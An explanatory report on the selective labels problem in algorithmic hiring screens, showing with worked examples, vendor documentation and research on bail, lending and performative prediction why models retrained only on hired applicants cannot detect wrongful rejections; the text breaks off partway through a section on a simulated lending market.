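# Missing feedback in hiring and screening models: whether a system can learn from the people it wrongly rejects

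## What a screening model is told about its own decisions

A screening model is software that scores job applicants to help an employer decide who goes on to the next stage of hiring. Some models read résumés, while others score recorded interviews or short online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and many of those employers buy from the same few vendors.

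Developers build a screening model from past cases and can improve it by adding newer ones. But the newer cases are one-sided, because an employer learns how the people it hired turned out and almost nothing about the people it rejected, including those who would have been good at the job. Whether the model can learn from wrongly rejecting good candidates depends first on what people record.

### From application to job performance

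When someone applies to a large company, the résumé goes into the employer's applicant tracking system, a database that holds each application with its date, the position and its current status. A vendor's software often handles the next step. Eightfold, which sells a résumé-matching model, draws on that database, the employer's personnel systems and what candidates and recruiters type in. Other vendors collect new data. The hiring platform pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues studied, had applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed.

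The model turns this material into a score. Eightfold's score rates a person's fit for a particular job from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, so the same person can score well for one opening and badly for another. The pymetrics score ran from 0 to 1.

The system then applies a cut-off to the score. At pymetrics the standard cut-off was 0.5, and a score below it produced the advice "do not recommend". The employer still made the formal decision, but Bommasani and colleagues treat the advice as equivalent to rejection because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many to feasibly read by hand. Eightfold's software can instead show recruiters a ranked list from which they may open any candidate, but a recruiter who stops reading after fifty names has also set a cut-off.

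The employer collects more records on applicants who score above the cutoff. Interviewers leave notes or ratings, and the tracking system logs any offer and the applicant's reply. Once a new hire starts work, managers enter reviews, promotions and eventually a leaving date into the personnel system. These entries are the closest the employer has to an outcome, meaning later evidence of whether the decision was right. The managers who write them usually have no contact with the vendor that built the screening model.

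The record of a candidate who falls below the cutoff ends with a change of status. Workday's *HiredScore AI for Recruiting* describes a product that lets recruiters make this change for one candidate at a time or in bulk. The product also gives recruiters statistics on their own work, such as the share of openings unfilled after 60 days and the share of recommendations they have not viewed. These statistics measure speed and use of the software, but not whether a rejection was right.

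Bommasani and colleagues had scores for about 4.2 million applications, but they had no independent measure of applicant quality and did not know how employers made their final choices. So even with that much data, they could not tell whether the people the models repeatedly rejected would have done those jobs well.

### Where the score comes from

Developers train a model by gathering past cases, attaching a recorded answer, called a label, to each one, and adjusting the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Retraining repeats this process on newer data, including data that the model's own decisions produced.

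What a screening model learns about its own decisions depends heavily on what serves as the label. Brookings' *Digital footprints and job matching* gives a simplified example in which a successful match is someone who wins quick promotion or good feedback from the employer and an unsuccessful one is someone who leaves early, so all the examples, good and bad, are people who got the job.

The company pymetrics built a model for each client, using at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The people in the negative examples had not failed at the job or even applied for it, and some of them might have been excellent at it. The model learned to tell the client's current staff from people in general, which is useful if the current staff are good and good people tend to resemble them.

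### Sixty out of a hundred

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job that 300 of them would do well. The model advances 100, and to keep the arithmetic simple the employer hires them all. Sixty succeed. Every decision then has one of four results:

| | Would do well | Would do badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced** | 60 right acceptances | 40 mistaken acceptances | 100 |
| **Rejected** | 240 mistaken rejections | 660 right rejections | 900 |
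| **Total** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call a mistaken rejection a false negative and a mistaken acceptance a false positive.

The employer can fill in the top row, but in the bottom row it knows only the total, 900. Its only measure of the model's performance is that 60 of the 100 people hired succeeded, and that figure would be the same however many of the rejected applicants were suitable. If none were suitable, the model found every good applicant, while a random draw of 100 would have found about six. If all 900 were suitable, a random draw would have found about 96, and the model did much worse than chance. The model and a random draw would do equally well if 540 of the rejected applicants were suitable.

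With the numbers in the table, the model finds twice as many good hires as a lottery, which would find about 30. It also misses four out of every five suitable people. The employer can't work out either fact from its own hiring records.

Vendors who check their products against real careers have the same problem, which researchers call selective labels because outcomes exist only for the people someone accepted. Eightfold's *Retaining and growing talent through skills-based hiring* compares promotion and retention among employees hired with different match scores. This is a better test than many because it uses what happened at work. But low scorers who were hired anyway probably had some other advantage, perhaps a referral or a striking interview, so they may be a poor guide to the low scorers nobody hired.

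### Lawn-care books and fired teachers

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2016) described this problem for general readers in *Weapons of math destruction*. She argues that a statistical system needs feedback that tells its operators when it has gone wrong, and that without it the system can keep producing bad results indefinitely. Amazon gets this feedback from clicks. If a faulty correlation led it to recommend lawn-care books to teenage girls, clicks would collapse and the company would adjust the algorithm until the recommendations improved.

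Her contrasting case is the Washington, D.C. school district. A consultancy, Mathematica, built the district a "value-added" model, which used pupils' test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to their progress. At the end of the 2010–11 school year the district fired 206 teachers whose overall evaluations fell below its threshold. One of them was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher with excellent reviews from her principal and her pupils' parents. The model's score made up half of her evaluation and outweighed the reviews. O'Neil argues that the system could never learn whether it was right. The firings even looked like proof of success, because the district had got rid of 206 teachers whom the system's own scores had labelled "bad".

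O'Neil extends the argument to employers who use credit scores to judge applicants, on the theory that people who pay bills promptly will also turn up on time. Those employers never learn how many good workers they have rejected as a result. InfoQ's *Book Review* of O'Neil adds the case of a start-up that has hired few women and trains a model on the engineers who did well there. If the firm measures success by whether it gets smart engineers who stay more than two years, the model may easily meet that standard, and the firm has no particular reason to look for the women it missed.

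The Amazon comparison only partly fits hiring. A drop in clicks reveals bad recommendations, which correspond to mistaken acceptances. It doesn't reveal books that Amazon should have recommended and didn't, which correspond to mistaken rejections. But customers can still search for those books and buy them, and Amazon records the purchases. If a rejected applicant does very well at another company, the evidence is in that company's records, not the first employer's. Websites can also make mistakes on purpose, because each one does little harm. O'Neil describes Google's ability to show two versions of an advertisement to ten million people each and count the clicks.

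The Washington case also differs from hiring in a way that makes hiring look harder. Wysocki had taught at the school for two years, so there was evidence about her work, but the district's formula gave it too little weight to save her job. An applicant rejected at the screening stage has no chance to produce such evidence.

### Errors and harms

In this report, a rejection is an error if the person would have done well, and harm is what the rejection does to the person, such as months without pay or a decision to stop looking for work. O'Neil's credit-score example is largely about harm. People with low scores struggle to find jobs, joblessness pushes them towards poverty, and poverty lowers their scores further. All of this can happen to someone who would have been a bad hire. A suitable applicant who is rejected but gets a better offer the next morning has suffered an error and hardly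 any harm.

The two leave different evidence. An error concerns work that never took place, so nobody can observe it directly. A harm does take place, and the applicant sees it at close range. That might seem to make harms the easier thing to learn from. But for a model to learn from a harm, four conditions have to hold:

1. Someone observes it.
2. Someone records it against the decision that caused it, so that the case carries more than the word "rejected".
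3. The record reaches whoever trains the model.
4. It counts in what training optimises, so that a model which causes less of it gets a better mark.

If any one of these fails, the model gets no feedback. The applicant who has spent eight months out of work has seen the harm, but the employer's database has no field for it. If she complains, the complaint may not reach the people who could change the model. HireVue, a large vendor of scored video interviews, tells corporate buyers in its 2026 guide that candidates who want to challenge a score should contact the employer, which can then ask HireVue for details of the assessment.

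The condition about optimisation is easy to overlook, because a developer can have information and still train a model towards something else. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, observe that developers benchmark most automated decision systems for predictive accuracy, with no mechanism to hold them accountable for good results in use. They want designers to distinguish between the prediction, the decision a person makes with it and the eventual outcome, and to evaluate all three. Developers can also train for other goals. HireVue's training method, for example, penalises score gaps between demographic groups as well as inaccuracy. This accounts for one kind of possible harm at the group level, but the penalty carries no information about whether any particular rejected person deserved a better score.

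### Three kinds of system

What reaches a model after a decision depends on how its makers built it and how they maintain it.

**A model trained once and left alone** receives no feedback on its decisions. HireVue's interview scoring is close to this type. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) reports that about 60 trained raters scored recorded interview answers against a written scale, with two or three raters per answer, and that the company fitted its models to those scores. The labels are expert opinions of the answers and include no data on job performance. Across 99,411 evaluated responses, the models' scores correlated with the raters' at 0.69 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That figure measures how well the models imitate the raters, not whether the raters could pick good employees.

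HireVue's *Artificial Intelligence + Hiring* describes the assessment models as locked before deployment and able to "learn" only when someone chooses to update them. HireVue keeps the same model for each group of candidates, so that everybody competing for the same job faces the same rules. Locking the model also has the advantage of keeping its own decisions out of its training. HireVue updates the models about once a year, and lists the usual reasons as customer feedback, changes in the role, better language technology, new research, data on group differences and tests on paid volunteers. It adds that employers can compare interview scores with the later performance of the people they hired. None of this would provide data on the later careers of the people they didn't hire.

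The company also watches for shifts in the overall distribution of scores, which should stay roughly bell-shaped. That check can catch a broken model or a changed pool of applicants. It would not catch the 240 mistaken rejections in the example, because a stable model can make the same mistakes every month without changing the distribution. HireVue addresses the concern that its software might miss exceptional people with unusual answers. It replies that human interviewers might have missed them too, that recruiters can always watch the recording, and that an assessment has several parts. These are reasonable safeguards for a single candidate if a recruiter actually looks, but they don't measure how many such people the system misses.

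**A model retrained on the employer's records** receives more information, mostly about people who got through. Oracle's *Overview of Suggested Candidates* advises that a customer needs about six months of its own recruiting data before the tool gives high-quality suggestions. Workday's *Responsible AI with HiredScore* (2026) describes learning sets with balanced shares of positive and negative examples of "considered candidates" for each group. The datasheet does not specify whether a positive example is someone a recruiter liked or someone who later did well. If the label is the recruiter's decision, retraining teaches the model to agree with recruiters, including those who saw its scores when deciding.

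In the running example, an employer that retrains the model on job performance has data only on the 100 people it hired, of whom 60 were good and 40 were bad. The next version can learn from the 40 mistaken acceptances to avoid similar applicants. The employer either leaves the 900 rejected applicants out of the data or includes them as negative examples, which mislabels the 240 who would have done the job well.

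**A general language model prompted to judge résumés** differs from the other screening models because its developer trained it mostly on text unrelated to the employer. A recruiter supplies a job description, a résumé and an instruction to rate the fit, and the model returns a rating. It doesn't learn from the decision afterwards, or from how well the people hired turn out. An employer could paste examples of past hires into the prompt, but those would come from the same records, which don't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

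Contracts tend to keep feedback about mistaken rejections from reaching model providers. HireVue uses language models from Anthropic and OpenAI for tasks such as summarising interviews and generating questions, and its own purpose-built models for scoring interviews. It assures buyers that no outside model provider trains on customer or candidate data, and that Anthropic, whose models run inside HireVue's own cloud account, never receives the data. This is good for privacy, but it also means that if an employer discovered a mistaken rejection, the people who train the underlying model would have no way to learn of it. The model may still change because providers retire old versions, which HireVue lists among its reasons for updates. A rejected applicant could therefore get a different answer next year for reasons unrelated to hiring.

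Vendors of specialised models use this as a selling point. Eightfold's *AI-powered talent matching* claims that a model trained on large sets of career data is more accurate and fairer than a prompted language model used alone. Outsiders have had little to check such claims against. Sood, in a 2026 student project at Stanford, notes that research on matching résumés to jobs has typically used stand-ins such as engagement signals or annotators' judgments of fit. Sood's benchmark, RecruitBench, instead records how far each candidate submitted by recruiters got in the hiring process. That is closer to the real decision, though a candidate who did not advance may still have been the right one.

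## Why a rejection leaves no outcome to learn from

Three variables describe each application. X is everything the employer recorded about the applicant before deciding, such as a résumé or game scores. D is the decision, 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. Y is the outcome, 1 if the person does well in the job and 0 if not. In the running example, the selective labels problem is that the employer has X and D for all 1,000 applicants but has Y only for the 100 people with D = 1.

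Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the court learns whether the defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge chooses release. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They could directly check one kind of mistake, which was releasing someone who then missed court. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom an algorithm rated as the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The researchers had no such record for the people the judges had jailed.

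D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same asymmetry in consulting work for a microlending company. If the model recommended rejecting a loan that a loan officer had approved, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower repaid. But if the model recommended approving a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record because the loan was never made.

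### Hidden outcomes and outcomes that never happen

There are two ways to understand a missing Y. In medicine, the outcome often exists but is hidden. A patient either has sepsis or doesn't, whether or not a doctor orders a test. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study what happens when developers record every untested patient as healthy. For instance, doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend testing them less often than men. Where these labels are wrong, a test could have revealed the patient's actual condition.

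Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) note in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that a rejected loan application cannot default. Similarly, a rejected job applicant never has a first year at the firm, so there is no job performance to measure. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have if accepted. The employer can observe Y(1) only for the people it hired, because for everyone else it refers to something that did not happen.

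The claim that a model was wrong to reject an applicant is counterfactual. It means she would have done well if the employer had hired her. The claim can be true and have good evidence behind it, but nobody can confirm it by examining the employer's records more closely.

The claim that a rejected applicant would have done well is vaguer than it sounds. D'Amour explains that using the notation means assuming that a person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person, and not on how that decision was made or on the decisions about other people. This assumption is fairly plausible for a small loan but less so for a sales job, where success may depend on which colleagues the firm hired to cover the same territory, or on whether the manager knows that the software advised against the new recruit. The claim therefore has to specify the team and the manager. The running example avoids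 this problem by stipulating that 240 of the rejected applicants would have succeeded in the job as it was.

Some of what an employer wants to know about applicants is already true before it hires anyone. For example, a test could show whether a rejected programmer can write working code. But the employer could find out whether she would stay for two years only by hiring her.

### How much the missing outcomes could change the answer

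Suppose the employer assumes nothing at all about the 900 people it rejected. Let q be the share of them who would have done well. The suitable share of all applicants is then

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × q = 0.06 + 0.9q

The first term covers the tenth of applicants who were accepted, 60% of whom succeeded. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the suitable share can be anything from 6% to 96%. The share of suitable people whom the model found is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.9q), which falls from 100% when q is 0 to 6.25% when q is 1. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 decisions that were right, is just as uncertain.

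| Suitable people among the 900 rejected | Suitable share of all applicants | Share of suitable people found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 100% | 96% |
| 240 | 30% | 20% | 72% |
| 900 | 96% | 6.25% | 6% |

Every row fits the employer's records equally well. The range for the suitable share is 90 percentage points wide because the employer rejected 90% of applicants, and it would be just as wide with a million applicants and the same proportions. If the employer accepted one applicant in a hundred, the range would be 99 points wide. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) trace this kind of reasoning to work that the economist Charles Manski began publishing in 1989.

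A narrower question can have a narrower range of possible answers. Suppose the employer is considering a replacement model that would also advance 100 people, 70 of whom the current model advanced too. If 45 of those 70 succeeded, the replacement would produce between 45 and 75 successes, depending on how the 30 new people turned out. The current model produced 60, so the employer can't tell which is better. If the two lists shared 95 names, 58 of them successes, the range would be only 58 to 63. D'Amour makes the general point that the uncertainty comes from people whom the new system would accept and the old one rejected. A replacement is therefore easiest to evaluate when it rejects almost the same people as the current model.

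An employer that has rejected 900 applicants can be fairly sure that some of them were suitable and some were not. But it must base that belief on something other than the outcomes in its records. The same is true of any more precise estimate, including those from the statistical methods discussed later.

### Recorded and unrecorded reasons for rejection

The most natural assumption is that a rejected applicant would have done about as well as an accepted applicant with the same recorded features. Whether this is reasonable depends on why the employer rejected applicants.

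If the decision depended only on X, the rejected should be no worse than accepted people with identical records. Statisticians then call the missing outcomes "missing at random", though the decisions need not be random. Formally, P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1 | X), meaning that once you know someone's records, knowing how they would have turned out doesn't help you predict whether they were accepted. When this condition fails, the outcomes are "missing not at random". Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of a lender whose staff override a good score because the applicant has a County Court Judgment, which the scoring model has no data on.

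A hiring model can overestimate applicants' chances of success when recruiters select people for reasons the data don't record. For example, a recruiter might phone 100 applicants with equivalent résumés, keep no notes, and hire the ten who impress her most, of whom eight succeed. A model trained on those ten would estimate an 80% chance of success for anyone with this résumé. If 30 of the 90 rejected applicants would also have succeeded, the true figure is 38%. With 100,000 applicants selected the same way, the model would still estimate 80%, with more confidence. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes such a model as estimating P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of success among selected applicants, when the employer wants P(Y | X), the chance among all applicants with the same recorded information.

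An automated cut-off avoids this trouble because no unrecorded impression affects the decision at that stage. The pymetrics models always gave the same score to the same game results, which let Bommasani and colleagues work out what recommendation each applicant would have received for every position in the data.

If an employer strictly follows a cut-off of 0.5, nobody who scores below it gets the job, so there are no outcomes for low scorers. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the usual statistical corrections rely on overlap, the condition that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. They argue that overlap is rarely reasonable to assume under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model may have no released murder defendants to learn from. The model will still make a prediction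 for such a defendant by extending patterns from other cases, and those patterns may not hold.

An employer that hires a thousand more people above the cut-off still learns nothing about how the people below it would have performed, unless it assumes that the relationship between score and performance is the same below the cut-off.

Reducing one of these two problems makes the other worse. If recruiters follow a fixed rule, the reasons for rejection are on record, but there are no outcomes for whole kinds of applicant. If recruiters can use discretion, they accept a few unusual people, but often for reasons that nobody wrote down, so those people's outcomes are a poor guide to how similar rejected applicants would have done.

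Most hiring processes have both problems, since interviewers choose among the people who clear the automated cut-off and may never record their impressions in the database. Applicants also affect who is hired. Rambachan and colleagues observe that borrowers decide whether to accept a bank's loan terms, probably using private information, and the same must be true of people weighing a job offer. An employer can't easily check how much this matters. Kozodoi and colleagues note that it is hard in practice to tell which kind of missingness a dataset has, because nobody recorded the factors that would settle it.

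### Why tests on accepted people mislead

Developers normally test a model by holding back some past cases and comparing its predictions with the known outcomes. Under selective labels, all of those cases are people somebody accepted. Measuring how much this distorts the result requires outcomes for applicants nobody selected, which employers almost never have.

Kozodoi and colleagues had repayment data on loans that would normally have been refused, because Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including some it would otherwise have rejected. Among 39,579 borrowers accepted in the ordinary way, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 66% of the randomly approved borrowers.

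These figures also give a rough idea of how many good borrowers Monedo was refusing. It had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents the same pool, then between 73% and 84% of those it refused would have fallen behind, and between 16% and 27% would have repaid. Data on the accepted borrowers alone could not have produced this estimate.

The researchers then used AUC to compare two ways of testing a scoring model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On the random sample, the model's AUC was about 0.80. Estimates based on accepted borrowers typically missed the true value by about 0.12, which is a large error because useful models differ by much less.

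They also simulated a lender with numbers close to those in the running example. It accepted 15% of applicants, and 70% of all applicants were bad risks. Tests on previously accepted people suggested that about 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad. In a representative group of applicants, the figure was about 21%. The accepted people had already passed an earlier version of the screen, so the test left out most of the applicants who could have exposed the model's mistakes.

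Measures of fairness can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the 1,000 applicants come from two groups of 500, and the model advances 50 people from each, of whom 30 succeed. The groups look identical in the employer's records. But if the model rejected 50 suitable people in one group and 190 in the other, it advanced 37.5% of the suitable people in the first group and under 14% in the second.

Coston and colleagues looked for this effect in 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 44.9% of which led to a loan. They had no outcomes for the rest, so they simulated both the lending decisions and the defaults, using patterns in the real data. They compared the risk scores that various models gave to applicants from disadvantaged and better-off regions. Tests on funded applicants understated the gap between the regions for all the models and overstated the AUC of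 some. The simulation assumed that lending depended only on recorded features, so these tests can mislead even when lenders have no unrecorded reasons for their decisions.

Rambachan and colleagues dropped that assumption in a study of personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. The credit score they examined looks more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones if you ignore unrecorded factors. They calculated how strong those factors would have to be for the difference to disappear across all applicants. Someone who knows the bank can then judge whether factors that strong are plausible, which is more useful than a single fairness figure that depends on an unstated assumption.

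Even when outcomes are missing, an employer can run one fairness check. It knows the model's decision, D, for everyone, so it can compare how often the model accepts people from different groups, although this doesn't show who was suitable. Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison and found that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants under US employment discrimination standards. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%.

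### How a biased employer can produce a model that favours the other side

Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, under certain conditions, a model trained on a prejudiced employer's records reverses the prejudice instead of copying it. They call this effect bias reversal.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 100 applicants with equivalent résumés. In an interview, the manager can tell that 30 people in each group have a 90% chance of success, 40 have a 60% chance and 30 have a 30% chance. The interview leaves no record. The average chance of success is 60% in both groups.

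The manager hires anyone from group A with at least a 60% chance of success but, out of prejudice, requires at least 80% for group B. The manager therefore hires 70 people from group A, of whom about 51 succeed, and 30 from group B, of whom 27 succeed. A model trained on the people hired estimates that applicants with this résumé have a 73% chance of success if they are from group A and a 90% chance if they are from group B. With a cut-off of 80%, it would accept all such applicants from group B and none from group A.

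The general proof follows the same steps. The success rate among hired people with a given résumé equals the average for all applicants with that résumé, plus an increase due to whatever the manager noticed in the interview. The higher the hiring standard for a group, the larger this increase is among those who meet it. The model has no data on the interview, so it attributes the increase to group membership.

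The result needs three conditions:

- The employer sees outcomes only for the people it hires.
- The manager judges everyone's prospects correctly on average but acts as though hiring from one group carried an extra cost. Economists call this taste-based discrimination.
- The manager uses information that predicts success and is missing from the data.

It also matters what the developer trains the model to predict. Rambachan and Roth show that the model inherits the prejudice if it learns to predict the manager's decision, or if the developer counts everyone the manager rejected as a failure. In the example, the three choices give these predictions:

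| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, from hired people only | 73% | 90% |
| Being hired, from all applicants | 70% | 30% |
| Being hired and succeeding, from all applicants | 51% | 27% |

The true chance of success is 60% for both groups, so all three models are wrong about both. Rambachan and Roth also ran simulations with New York police data on searches for contraband. They removed some recorded searches to create different degrees of bias against African Americans, and the predictions moved in the directions their theorems imply. Because they created the bias themselves, the simulations confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in practice.

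There are good reasons to doubt that this effect is common in hiring. Rambachan and Roth point out that developers of hiring algorithms often use the human decision as the label. The pymetrics method of comparing current employees with random profiles looks closer to predicting that decision than to predicting success among people hired. The theorem also assumes that the employer measures outcomes without bias, but a manager who demands more of group B before hiring may well grade its members more harshly afterwards. If the model can't use group membership and nothing else in the data reveals it, the effect can go in either direction. And if the manager hires nobody from group B with a particular résumé, the data contain no success rate for those applicants that could be inflated.

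Bias reversal, when it does occur, doesn't mean the model has identified the people the manager wrongly rejected. The model overrates 70 of the 100 people in group B, including the 30 with poor prospects. An employer that acted on the 90% prediction and hired all 100 would see about 60 succeed.

### Human recruiters have the same gap

Human decision-makers have the same problem. A recruiter doesn't normally find out how the people she rejected would have done, so 20 years of experience may consist largely of watching the people she chose. Judges likewise don't normally learn how the defendants they jail would have behaved if released. Liu and colleagues stress that an automated system should be compared with whatever the organisation would do without one, and in hiring that usually means relying on people who lack the same outcomes.

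People have information that models lack, but they don't necessarily use it well. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from the recorded facts of the case, then used its predictions to set the order in which defendants would be released. The resulting decisions were much better than the judges' own. Whatever unrecorded factors swayed the judges, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, seemed to make their decisions worse.

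When recruiters disagree with one another, or change their minds from one day to the next, they let in some unusual applicants whose outcomes a model can learn from. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill tested a hiring algorithm in a field experiment for white-collar jobs. The candidates it selected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and were more productive once hired. The gains came from the kinds of candidates whom earlier screeners had judged inconsistently and with bias, such as graduates of non-elite colleges and applicants without referrals. A model that applies one cut-off to everyone removes much of that inconsistency, and with it a source of evidence about the people below the cut-off.

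## What happens when a model is retrained on the people it accepted

When an employer retrains its screening model to fix the previous version's mistakes, the new data show only the mistaken acceptances. Over several rounds of retraining, this can make a small early error permanent.

### Overrating corrects itself and underrating doesn't

Suppose a model overrates people from a certain college. The employer hires them, many do badly, and the next version lowers their scores. If the model underrates them instead, the employer stops hiring them and gets no new outcomes, so the estimate stays the same, however wrong it is.

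Bad luck alone can cause this. Suppose 60% of the college's graduates would succeed in the job. The employer doesn't know that, so it hires three and will stop recruiting there if fewer than half succeed. The chance that none succeeds is 0.4³, or 6.4%, and the chance that exactly one does is 3 × 0.6 × 0.4², or 28.8%, so the employer has a 35% chance of wrongly dropping the college. If it waits for 20 hires before deciding, the chance falls to about 13%.

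But an employer that retrains regularly makes this decision each time. The table adds a second college, where only 40% would succeed. It also adds an employer that reviews its record after every further hire and stops for good once fewer than half have succeeded.

| When the employer decides | Chance of dropping the 60% college | Chance of dropping the 40% college |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after 3 hires | 35% | 65% |
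| Once, after 20 hires | 13% | 76% |
| After 3 hires and every later one | 59% | 100% |
| After 20 hires and every later one | 29% | 100% |

Frequent review guarantees that the employer eventually drops the worse college. It also makes the employer much more likely to drop the better one, because the employer stops hiring from a college after a single bad run and then sees no new results that could change its decision.

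The employer's estimates also become too low on average. Suppose an employer makes three hires from each of many colleges, all with a true success rate of 60%. At first its estimates average 60%, because lucky and unlucky results cancel out. The employer then hires only from the 65% of colleges where at least two hires succeeded, and its estimates for those colleges move towards 60% as results come in. The estimates for the other 35% stay at 0% or 33%, so the overall average falls to about 48%.

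### A model that rejects 90% of a fully suitable pool

In the college example, the employer's estimate for each college depends only on that college's graduates. A trained model usually applies one formula to everybody, so the success of the people it accepts can lower the scores of the people it rejects. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that the resulting errors can be as large as the formula allows.

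Their proof uses an example in which each applicant has one recorded feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. Every applicant would succeed if accepted. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which must lie between 0 and an upper limit such as 5. An applicant's score is θ times x, and the model accepts anyone who scores at least 0. The predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), so an applicant who scores 0 has a predicted chance of 50%.

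Suppose 1,000 people apply and the employer starts with θ = 0.1. The 900 applicants with x = −1 get a predicted chance of success of 47.5%, just below the cut-off, and the other 100, with x = +1, get 52.5%. The employer hires the 100, and all of them succeed. Retraining then picks the θ that best fits these 100 successes. A higher θ always fits them better, so θ rises to 5. The model now gives applicants with x = +1 a 99.3% chance of success and those with x = −1 a 0.7% chance. The next round produces the same data and the same θ, so the model keeps rejecting 90% of applicants indefinitely, while the employer's records show a perfect success rate.

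If the employer had outcomes for all 1,000 people, retraining would set θ to 0, because raising it would worsen the predictions for 900 people and improve them for only 100. Everyone would then score 0 and get the job.

The construction is very artificial. An employer whose applicants are all suitable doesn't need a screening model. The formula also has no intercept, the constant that would let a model give everyone a high score. With an intercept, the model could fit the 100 successes by predicting success for all applicants. And if θ could go below 0, even a model trained on everyone's outcomes would settle at about −2.2 and reject the 100 people with x = +1, because this formula can only raise one group's score by lowering the other's. So the proof shows that retraining on accepted people can fail completely, but not how often real hiring models fail this way.

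### When retraining settles down

The example assumes that applicants don't react to the model. In practice, they might learn which keywords raise their scores and add them to their résumés, or take a course and become better candidates. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the people and data they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced this framework.

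If each new model changes the applicants, retraining might chase them forever. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when it stops. They call a model stable if it is the best model for the very data that it produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- ε measures how far the population shifts when the model changes by a given amount.
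- β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the direction in which training pushes the model.
- γ measures how sharply the training loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit.

If the developer has outcomes for everyone, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges when this ratio is below 1. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds would remove at least 99.9% of the initial distance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, note that this convergence theorem holds even if no available model could predict perfectly. But Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, warn that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails.

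A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Another model might produce a better population and make fewer errors on it, but retraining wouldn't find it. Selective labels add a more basic problem, which arises even in the easiest case for the theorem. In the example with 900 rejected applicants, ε is 0 because nobody reacts to the model, and retraining on accepted people settles after one round on a model that rejects 90% of a fully suitable pool. If an employer's model hardly changes from one year to the next, that is therefore no reassurance that it works well.

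### Assuming the worst about rejected applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a correction that uses the recorded features of rejected applicants. The developer sets a lower and an upper limit on each rejected person's chance of success. Training then uses real outcomes for accepted applicants and, for rejected ones, whichever limit gives the model's prediction the larger penalty. The researchers smooth this calculation so that ordinary training methods can handle it.

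A range from 0% to 100% for a rejected applicant's chance of success is always valid but uninformative. Assuming that similar people have similar chances narrows the range. Suppose 70% of accepted applicants with a test score of 60 succeed, and the developer knows that the chance of success changes by at most one percentage point per point of score. A rejected applicant who scored 50 must then have a chance between 60% and 80%.

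They prove that the repaired model stays within a bounded distance of the stable model that full outcomes would produce. This bound shrinks as the employer rejects fewer people and the ranges get narrower. They don't prove that the repaired procedure converges.

Working through the earlier example by hand shows a weakness in this guarantee, which is that a model can have nearly the right parameters and still make very different decisions from the right model. If the employer uses the full range from 0 to 1 for the 900 rejected people, the smoothed formula gives a θ of about 0.11. This is much closer to the ideal value of 0 than 5 is, but any θ above 0 puts the 900 below the cut-off, so the model still rejects them all. Knowing that at least 12% of them would succeed would be enough to change this, because retraining would then give a θ of exactly 0 and the model would accept everyone.

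The researchers tested the method in a simulated lending market built from US credit-score data. In each of 400 rounds, the lender scored 100,000 applicants, approved those with at least a 50% predicted chance of repaying, and retrained its model. Credit scores then changed in response to the model, rising for people likely to repay and falling for the rest. The lender also faced a penalty for giving Black and white applicants different average scores.

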